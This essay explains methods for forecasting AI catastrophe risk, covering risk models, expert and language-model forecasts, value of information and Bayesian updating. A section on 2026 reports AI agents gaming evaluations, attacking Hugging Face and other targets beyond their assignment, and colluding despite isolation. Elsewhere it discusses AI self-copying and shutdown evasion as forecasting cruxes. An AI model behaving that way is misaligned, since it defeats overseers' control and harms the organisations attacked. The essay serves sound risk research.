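Carlsmith estimated his six probabilities by judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to connect each step to measurements. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do rather than on the risk, which also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how much damage results. They show how the six steps of their method fit together in an example with invented numbers.

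The modeller begins by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method. Nobody can model every combination, so she picks some that represent the rest. Suppose one scenario is that criminals break into hospitals' computer networks and demand money. She then breaks this scenario into quantities she can estimate: the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each stage, and the loss from a successful attack.

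She then estimates the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. She needs this estimate to separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that would have occurred anyway. Next, she looks for key risk indicators, which are measurements that help predict the quantities in the model. One might be a new AI system's score on a test of hacking skill.

Experts then estimate how AI with a given score would change each quantity. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, a modified version of the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, discuss the differences and revise. Few people know both AI and hospital security well, so Murray and colleagues are also exploring whether language models can make some of the estimates, after a comparison with human experts. In the example, the middle estimates are:

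| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then taking control of the network | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of then forcing a payment | 50% | 50% |
| Average loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Annual loss | $30 million | $108 million |

Without AI there are 1,000 attempts a year, of which 1.5% succeed, and with AI there are 1,800, of which 3% succeed. These increases multiply, so the annual loss becomes 3.6 times as large. A test that measured only the chance of getting in would miss most of the increase.

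The last step accounts for the experts' uncertainty. Suppose they are 90% sure that the number of attempts is between 900 and 3,600, that the overall success rate is between 1% and 9%, and that the average loss is between $0.5 million and $8 million. Multiplying the three highest values gives about $2.6 billion, but all three are unlikely to be that high at once. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, favoring likelier values, and multiplies the three values. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each result occurs.

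If the three uncertainties are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle result is still $108 million. About 90% of the results fall between $16 million and $720 million, and the model gives about a 9% chance of annual losses above $500 million. A regulator could compare that chance with a legal limit. American aviation rules already set such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

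The 9% chance of losing more than half a billion dollars assumes that the three quantities are independent. But if hospitals are worse defended than the experts think, attackers may succeed more often and also do more damage each time. If all three quantities were always high or low together, the chance would be about 21%.

Murray and colleagues admit that there is little data on harm already caused by AI to check such models against. A model of frequent harms can at least be shown to be wrong, for example if it predicts ten times the usual losses and the next year's losses are normal. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. A decline in trust or morals is similarly diffuse, so it could enter such a model only through its effect on a particular quantity, such as the number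 of people willing to attack a hospital.

### From a mechanism to a catastrophe

Engineers have used similar methods for decades. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divided a reactor accident into failures of individual parts and estimated the chance of each combination. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that these methods fit advanced AI badly. Engineers can list most of the ways a valve might fail, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI system might do, and its mistakes can look like good answers.

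Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. It remains unsettled how many scenarios a model must cover, how detailed each should be, how to test the results and who should keep the models up to date. Bayesian networks, which represent how one event changes the chance of another, could handle the dependence in the hospital example. But they require many conditional probabilities, which experts find difficult to estimate accurately.

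Even a perfect model of attacks on hospitals wouldn't give the chance that AI kills 800 million people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the further steps needed: the initial harm must spread widely, attempts to stop it must fail, and it must grow into a catastrophe for civilisation. For the outcome to be existential, recovery must also fail. The paper stresses that each step needs its own evidence. For instance, a demonstration that an AI system can break into a network supports only the start of one route.

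They also treat extinction as needing a separate argument. The running example doesn't require that argument, but the forecaster would still need to explain how the damage reaches hundreds of millions of people and why repairs, medical care and emergency supplies don't prevent most of the deaths.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, so their analysis can identify missing steps in an argument but not how likely those steps are. They also warn that blocking one route to catastrophe doesn't remove the others. For example, a ban on AI in weapons systems wouldn't reduce the risk from engineered diseases.

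### Looking for evidence that both sides would accept

With so many steps, a forecaster needs to know which evidence is worth collecting. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, and the other 11 were specialists worried about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, debated and made forecasts together. Half the skeptics spent at least 80 hours on the project.

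They used a narrower definition of existential catastrophe than Carlsmith's, covering only extinction or a collapse so deep that, for instance, the population stays below a million for a million years. The concerned group's median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small convergence came from events outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

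When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%. So the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also agreed about one important step, that AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed about how often such systems would have dangerous aims and, as in the tournament, about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. In another form of the dispute about multiplying steps, skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and one concerned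 participant replied that survival also required many things to go right.

The participants then looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median skeptic thought there was a 1% chance of this, but said such a finding would raise their forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would become slightly less worried without such a finding.

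Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that resolving even this crux could be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Such a small effect is not very surprising because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, two people would probably disagree less already if one question could be expected to bring them much closer together. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% also can't consistently expect to change her mind much. If she thought she had more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise her forecast to 1%, it should already be above 0.1%.

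### Measuring what an answer is worth

To compare questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a score called value of information. It measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty about the catastrophe. If she gives the catastrophe a probability of p, her uncertainty is:

−p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

This measure of uncertainty is zero when she is certain and largest when p is 50%. For each question, she works out how uncertain she would be after a yes and after a no, and averages the two, weighting each by how likely that answer is. The value of the answer is her present uncertainty minus this average. Dividing that value by her present uncertainty gives the share of it that the answer would remove on average. A question whose answer revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%.

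Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI systems. Her forecast would rise to 6% if they found it and fall to 1% if they didn't. Learning the result would remove about 8% of her uncertainty on average. With the figures assumed earlier for a large fall in public trust, learning whether trust has fallen would remove only about 1%. Both examples are invented, but they show how a question can be relevant to a catastrophe and still be a poor use of her time.

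The score is also lower for warning signs that are unlikely to appear. The skeptics would raise their forecasts about thirteenfold if AI caused two deadly accidents by 2030, the second larger than the first. They gave this only about a 0.25% chance, so on average they would gain little from waiting to see whether it happens. A forecaster should still keep a separate list of such events, even if she spends little time looking for them, because one would matter a great deal if it happened.

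For both skeptics and concerned participants, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from a shift among superforecasters, and concerned participants from a shift among five named AI safety researchers. This may be sensible, since those people would presumably have learned something new, but it gives a forecaster little to investigate for herself, and the two groups trusted different people.

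In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would noticeably change the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. After a quick first round of scoring, eight superforecasters and 11 worried experts scored a selection more carefully. For the superforecasters, the new questions with answers by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

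The superforecasters gave their highest score to a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 without the world then managing to reduce the danger. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. The experts gave their highest score, 14.7%, to a question about whether anyone would have built a highly capable AI system by 2070 that also did well on tests of its aims. Among the questions for 2030, both groups gave their highest score to one about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet.

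McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters consider four of the best questions together in a conditional tree, where each branch is a possible set of answers with its own forecast. The superforecasters would be about 11 times as worried as before if all four answers were bad, and about 0.3 times as worried if none were.

One question in the careful round was whether, by 2050, charitable giving in the United States would fall dramatically, corruption would rise dramatically in the United States or Europe, or autocracy would spread dramatically around the world. This is close to the complaint that society is getting worse. Learning the answer would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by only about 0.26% and the experts' by about 0.25%. The superforecasters ranked the question sixth of the seven with horizons beyond 2030, and the experts ranked it last of the six they saw. On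 average, a yes answer would leave the superforecasters' forecasts unchanged and slightly lower the experts'.

McCaslin and colleagues picked this question at random from those that did badly in the first round, as a check on that round, so its low score is no surprise. But another question picked in the same way, about AI buying goods and services on its own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

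In the adversarial collaboration, questions about AI becoming a partisan issue and about faster American economic growth had no value for the median member of either group. The collaboration scored no questions that measured public morals, trust in other people or the welfare of children. Among the high-ranking questions, the closest to a broad social indicator was about war between major powers, which was the concerned group's second most valuable question with an answer by 2030. If two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia formally declared war on each other and stayed at war for at least a year, the concerned group's median forecast would rise to 40%, while the skeptics' would rise only from 0.12% to 0.20%.

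So neither study found that a general social trend was among the most useful evidence. This is only weak evidence against relying on such trends. The samples were tiny, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between individual questions, and participants in the adversarial collaboration had spent ten minutes or less on most of the questions. The second study also doesn't independently confirm the first, since its eight superforecasters had also taken part in the first. And the scores measure what people expect to learn, which may differ from what they ought to learn.

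### What AI systems did in 2026

Several findings from 2026 bear on particular steps in Carlsmith's argument, and the strongest evidence is about capability. METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for its later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced recent figures by up to a fifth. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

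These results make it more likely that systems able to carry out long plans will exist before 2050, but they don't show that such systems can be left to work alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Better evidence of capability can raise Carlsmith's estimate by only a limited amount. If the chance that advanced planning systems become feasible rises from 65% to 95% and nothing else changes, the estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.5%. Doubling the probability that such systems are much harder to build safely than unsafely would double the estimate. A forecaster who already expects powerful AI can therefore learn more from how systems behave than from higher benchmark scores.

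In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. This supports Carlsmith's claim that a system may seek access it was never given because the access helps with some other aim. However, the damage was far below a trillion dollars, and the agents were working on hacking tasks, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems doing ordinary office work.

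The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident also bears on whether people can regain control. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, then moved to contain them. A week's delay might matter much more with a system that could copy itself or do serious physical damage.

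Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar tendency in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so these percentages don't predict how often the public version would do the same. They are still evidence against the hope that greater capability alone will make models stay within their instructions more reliably.

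In other cases, human error had given the systems more access than intended. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations in which the breaches occurred. The breaches are therefore good evidence that developers can fail to contain their systems, but weaker evidence that the systems had aims of their own.

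Companies also held some systems back. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The test results make it more likely that safe systems are hard to build, but the decision to shelve the model makes it less likely that a company will release an unsafe one whenever it looks profitable.

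There is much less evidence about the step from a security breach to hundreds of millions of deaths. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A forecaster should want outside confirmation of both conclusions, as with OpenAI's figures on chatbot safety.

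## Combining the evidence and checking the result

A forecaster who has a prior, a social trend and some mechanism-specific evidence can combine them into one probability for the running example, an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050. All her inputs are illustrative.

She starts with a prior of 1%, which she settled on before the AI incidents of 2026. Her social trend is a measured fall in public trust. She gives it a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, because she has already looked directly at how governments regulate AI. For the mechanism-specific evidence, such as AI agents breaking into computers they had no permission to enter, she uses a ratio of 3. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, so the calculation is:

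0.0101 × 1.1 ≈ 0.0111, or about 1.1%

0.0111 × 3 ≈ 0.0333, or about 3.2%

Her forecast has more than tripled, almost entirely because of what AI systems did. To say that AI will "probably" end in catastrophe, she would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio above 30.

She uses a single ratio for all the incidents together because they involved similar models from a few companies. If she had given each of four incidents a ratio of 3 and multiplied the ratios, the combined ratio would have been 81, and her estimate would have risen from 1% to 45%.

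Other forecasters may start elsewhere. The same evidence gives these results for a low, a middle and a high prior:

| Prior | With the trend only | With the trend and the mechanism evidence | With the mechanism evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.33% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 26.8% | 25.0% |

The last column applies when the prior already reflects the fall in trust, as a prior from a recent expert panel probably does. Leaving the trend out changes the middle forecast by only 0.3 percentage points.

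### Which input matters most

To find out which input affects her forecast most, she can vary each one over the range she considers plausible while holding the others fixed. Varying the ratio for the trend from 1 to 1.5 changes her forecast from 2.9% to 4.3%. Varying the ratio for the mechanism evidence from 1 to 10 changes it from 1.1% to 10%. Varying the prior from 0.1% to 10% changes it from 0.33% to 26.8%, about an 80-fold difference.

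The forecast therefore depends mostly on the prior and very little on the trend. Raising the trend's likelihood ratio from 1.1 to 1.2 would move the forecast only from 3.2% to 3.5%. The forecaster would do better to spend her time asking why she chose a prior of 1% rather than 0.1% or 10%.

Averaging the three results doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer depends on the type of average. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3.3%.

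### Estimates from experts and language models

The Forecasting Research Institute put nearly the same question to its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026, and in September it published answers from language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI: experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
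| Catastrophe caused by AI: language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: experts | not given | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause: language models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The forecaster's 3.2% lies between the experts' 2% and the models' 6%. This suggests that she hasn't made a gross mistake, but it doesn't confirm her inputs, since another prior would have given a very different answer. The comparison is more useful for the extreme results, because someone who arrives at 27% or 0.33% should be able to explain what most of the experts have missed.

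AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 5% probability for the same threshold and deadline. The lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the institute asked different people, and many in the earlier group had ties to effective altruism.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) presents weekly forecasts made by AI models. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, and the institute takes the median. At launch the institute used GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. These were the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with only one allowed from each model family. For 2050 the models' answers ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

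The best reason to take these forecasts seriously is the models' record on questions that resolve quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores on its benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions, and it cautions that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

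Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method. It also points to the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had seen. A model can look like an excellent forecaster just by copying the market. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but copying is a real concern for AIRO too, because a model that searches the web may find the expert panel's forecasts. It would therefore be unsafe to treat AIRO and the panel as independent.

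Even if AI's parity on short-term questions is real, it might not extend to this question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the institute's staff, describes several kinds of question on which nobody has shown that AI forecasts well, including questions about the distant future and about AI progress. The running example involves both. Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In the summer of 2026, for example, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of several famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year at 5%. Some experts see these misses as one large correlated error, which need not continue. Others suspect that starting from base rates works badly for AI, though it works well on most subjects.

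### How the forecast depends on AI progress

The experts forecast a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute reports 0.08% and 1%, so the forecast under rapid progress is more than twelve times as high.

These conditional forecasts fit the overall ones reasonably well. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, an overall forecast of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. The forecasts for 2030 imply about 24%, and those for 2100 about 38%. These implied chances don't have to match exactly, because progress could be somewhere in between and the median forecast on each question may come from a different expert.

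They also give the forecaster a way to check her ratio of 3. An expert who raised an estimate from 2% to 5% on learning that progress would certainly be rapid would be using a ratio of about 2.6. By choosing 3, the forecaster is treating the incidents of 2026 as slightly stronger evidence than that. She may be right, because the incidents concern how AI systems behave as well as how capable they are, but she should be prepared to explain why.

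AIRO tests a much smaller difference in progress. In September, the four models' median forecast for the best score on the capabilities index in March 2027 was 176. The institute then asked each model to assume a score that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. This raised their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The factor applies to the 2030 forecast, not to the 6% forecast for 2050.

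*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a similar dependence in forecasts of a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert in biology and biosecurity put the risk at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

As with weak institutions, these figures don't show how much safer the world would become if governments slowed AI down, because some of the danger might come from something that accompanies rapid progress, such as fiercer competition between companies. AI forecasters may also handle conditional questions badly. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv,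 a computer strategy game, to study whether AI forecasters can tell causes from mere associations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

The expert panel also considered a social trend, the decline of democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expects the number to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three do. Experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

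Here the experts treat a social trend partly as an effect of AI. The collapse of several large democracies would be a sign that AI had progressed rapidly, and rapid progress goes with a higher risk of catastrophe. But the panel's scenarios describe progress up to 2030. By 2040 a forecaster would know how fast AI had advanced, so the collapse should raise her forecast only if it did further damage, such as weakening the governments that oversee AI companies.

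### Why 272 experts gave higher figures

Another 2026 study seems to contradict all of these estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

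On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments take no additional measures. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both are about 70 times the 0.3% that the institute's panel gave for 2030.

The main reason is that the definitions of catastrophe differ. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The running example requires more than 800 million deaths.

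The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the institute's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, so five years of such losses would total well over $100 billion. Much of that crime may not involve AI, but harm on this scale could count as catastrophic in the Delphi study without killing anyone.

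The institute's own panel gave a median forecast of 62% for the smaller AI-driven event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, which is 31 times its median forecast of 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year.

A rough calculation can adjust for the difference in death tolls. Under the simplified rule for wars, a third as many wars reach a death toll ten times as high. Going from one million deaths to 800 million takes about 2.9 tenfold steps, which divides the probability by about 24. If AI disasters followed the same rule, a 21% chance of a million deaths would become a 0.9% chance of 800 million. That is three times the panel's 0.3%, whereas the unadjusted 21% is 70 times as high. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow the rule, and the 21% also includes financial and intangible harm, so the figure for deaths alone should be lower.

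Several other differences probably explain some of the rest of the gap. The Delphi figures are estimates of risk if nobody adds new safeguards, whereas the panel's 0.3% allows for whatever governments and companies may do. When the Delphi experts assumed cost-effective safeguards, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that each expert rated only risks within their own field.

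It would also be wrong to add the 18 risks together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

Many of the risk categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe. Readers can easily miss such limits in a short account. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for the public, mentions the 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" in its list of main findings but defines the term further down the page.

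### When language models answer 10%

A November 2026 paper also gives a figure of 10%, but for another question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%.

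This question has no deadline, so it covers disasters in 2300 as well as in 2040. It includes humanity permanently losing power even if few people die, but excludes a disaster that kills a billion people if humanity recovers. So the 10% can't be compared directly with AIRO's 6% by 2050.

The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Human AI researchers who answered the same question were far more divided. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are not independent judgements. A forecaster who treated them as 241 separate opinions would count many of the same human opinions repeatedly.

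More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable models understand the danger better, but price is an imperfect measure of capability, and developers also train their models differently. Answers from the same model changed noticeably between runs, so Kauk averaged five runs to get more stable figures. A single chatbot reply is even weaker evidence than these averages.

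### Keeping a record that someone can score

Narayanan and Kapoor added a preface to the reissue of their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in which they complain that such numbers "launder vague intuitions" by making them look quantitative. A forecaster can partly answer this complaint by writing down where her number came from. Her record should contain:

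1. The exact question and the date of the forecast.
2. The prior, its source and the date after which she counted new evidence.
3. Each likelihood ratio, with the two probabilities behind it and her reasons for them.
4. The result as a range, with the inputs that produce each end.
5. The signs that would change her forecast, and by how much.
6. Some nearer questions, with her forecasts for them.

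The date in the second item prevents double counting. If she takes the panel's 2% as her prior, she should count only what she has learned since the survey closed on 10 June 2026. That includes the July attack on Hugging Face, but not a fall in trust that began decades ago. With a likelihood ratio of 3 for the new evidence, her forecast would be 5.8%.

She might report about 3%, with a range of 1% to 9%. The low and high ends come from priors of 0.3% and 3%, with the same two ratios. The range shows how her answer depends on her assumptions. It doesn't mean she is 90% sure that the true probability lies within it.

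She can also check whether the signs she lists are consistent with her forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that testers will find an AI system copying itself and evading shutdown outside the laboratory by 2030, and that this would raise her forecast from 3.2% to 8%. If they don't find one, her forecast must fall to about 2.7%, because 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2.7% ≈ 3.2%. If she would stay at 3.2% in that case, her figures are inconsistent.

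The reasons behind a forecast matter because an accurate number can still be useless. The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if their forecast was perfect, they couldn't learn from it that people would get this power from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a forecast of a 3% chance of catastrophe whether to guard against engineered diseases or against AI systems that escape control.

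Nearer questions are necessary because the forecast itself will be almost impossible to score. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, a forecast of 0.33% scores 0.00001 and one of 3.2% scores 0.001. Both are nearly perfect, so the scores would barely distinguish two people who disagreed by about a factor of ten.

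Questions with less lopsided odds are more revealing. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who said 80% would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. The question bears on whether governments will act before a disaster. Its wording also matters. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

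Forecasters can choose other questions for other steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect $31 billion of reported cybercrime losses in 2026 if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow, and forecasters will soon be able to check those estimates against the FBI's figures. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a capability question about how long a task METR will find AI systems able to complete. For direct harm, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether, by 2030, AI systems will cause harm such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

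Harford likes AIRO's inclusion of smaller disasters because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger ones. But forecasting cybercrime well would be only weak evidence that someone can forecast mass deaths. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to their views of the long-run risks.

### Common errors

Most mistakes in these forecasts leave signs that a reader can look for:

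| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the probability instead of the odds | A prior of 40% and a ratio of 3 give 120% |
| Counting the same evidence twice | The prior comes from a recent panel, but the evidence is older than the survey |
| Changing the threshold | A 10% chance of $100 billion in losses appears beside a 2% chance of 800 million deaths |
| Dropping the deadline | An estimate for all future time appears as a forecast for 2050 |
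| Dropping a condition | "Experts say 5%" leaves out that this assumes rapid AI progress |
| Choosing trends after seeing the figures | Every indicator on the list has worsened |
| Treating related opinions as independent | The number of people or models that agree is the main argument |
| Claiming too much precision | The forecast is 3.2%, with no range and no account of the prior |

A dated record also shows when a forecaster has changed her prior after seeing the result, which the final forecast alone can't show. Suppose she gets 3.2%, thinks this is too low, and raises her prior to 10%, which gives 27%. She may have remembered a good argument for the higher prior, in which case she should add it to the record and keep the earlier version. If she raised the prior only because she thought the answer was too low, the new calculation is not a reason to believe the 27%.
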